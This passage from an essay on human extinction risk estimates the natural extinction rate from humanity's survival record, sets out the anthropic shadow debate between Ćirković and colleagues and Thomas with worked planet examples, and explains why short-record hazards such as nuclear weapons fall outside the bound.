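| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe in one, but the record would be strong evidence against it. Unlike Gott's rule, this method doesn't need a prior for how long species last, because it only compares how well different rates explain the record. It does assume that the rate is constant, or at least no higher now than its past average.

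At one in 87,000 a year, the chance that natural causes end humanity in the next two centuries is about 0.2%, too small to matter to a forecast of the first interstellar voyage. The low risk also weakens one of Gott's reasons for hurrying to Mars. He described a colony as life insurance against the kinds of events that drive mammal species extinct, but by this estimate a century without a colony carries a natural extinction risk of less than 1 in 870. The urgency has to come from the chance that spaceflight will end, or from dangers we create.

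### The records nobody could see

People can only find a history in which humanity has survived, however dangerous the world is. This is a selection effect like the one that makes people remember successful inventions, except that here failure would leave nobody to observe it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that natural disasters look rarer than they are because people can only observe a past that humans survived. Suppose that a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have an eruption over a million years, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

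The gap is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates for events nobody could survive deserve no confidence. They thought the problem mattered most for hazards that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as impact craters and volcanic ash. Astronomers can also count asteroids and exploding stars directly, which reduces the bias.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the calculation leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose there are ten million dangerous planets, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and ten million safer ones, with a 10% chance. On both kinds, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everybody. After 20 periods, we look for planets with exactly two eruptions in their past.

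| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 10 million |
| Still inhabited after 20 periods | 64 | 1.5 million |
| Still inhabited, with exactly two eruptions | 18 | 28,500 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on a dangerous planet often find few eruptions in their past. Two eruptions in 20 periods is 15 times as common among survivors on the dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% per period, as among survivors on the safer planets, where it is 10%. But the safer planets have about 24,000 times as many survivors, so people who find two eruptions in their past should favor the safer rate by about 1,600 to 1. Two heads in 20 coin tosses favor a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by exactly the same margin. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't change these odds, because a planet that has had two has a 1% chance of still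 being inhabited at either rate.

Thomas also imagines a historian on Mars who studies the Earth. She could have discovered that everyone here was dead, so nothing is missing from her data, and she can estimate the risk from the record in the ordinary way. A historian on Earth has the same facts and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also defended the simple estimate but called its conclusion extremely uncertain.

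One can still resist Thomas's argument. Suppose eruptions are equally likely on every planet, and there are so many planets that somebody is bound to survive somewhere. People who think of themselves only as random survivors will then ignore how rare survivors are, and for them two eruptions will favor the dangerous rate by 15 to 1. Thomas avoids this by counting the survival of this particular planet as evidence. Most people think this is right in ordinary cases, but he acknowledges that philosophers dispute the principles involved.

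The disagreement matters little for human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their upper bound on the extinction rate against the possibility that a species needs a long time to develop science, so that only old species can examine their own past. If the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step, the bound loosens by less than a factor of two, however long that step usually takes. When extinction rates are high, the few species that develop science do so early, so their records are short. Humanity's 200,000-year record is therefore still evidence against high rates.

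The record becomes useless only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the smaller correction is a mistake, because a species that took a long time to develop science must also have survived that long.

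Other species provide a check independent of this argument, because their extinction would not have stopped us from existing. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Species in the human lineage typically lasted about 970,000 years. Both figures are well within the bound.

### Hazards with a short record

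The bound covers only dangers that were present throughout the record and have not grown since, so it does not cover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that weapons as powerful as nuclear bombs became possible only in the last century, and that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

The same method gives a very weak bound for nuclear weapons, because people have lived with them for only 81 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, humanity would still have had about a 10% chance of surviving that long. At that rate, it would have about a 0.3% chance of lasting another 200 years. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons come from studies of how nuclear wars start and what they would do, not from our survival so far.

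Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest upper bound on the annual risk from all natural hazards combined. Both inputs are guesses, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. A technology that nobody has built yet has no track record from which to bound its risk.
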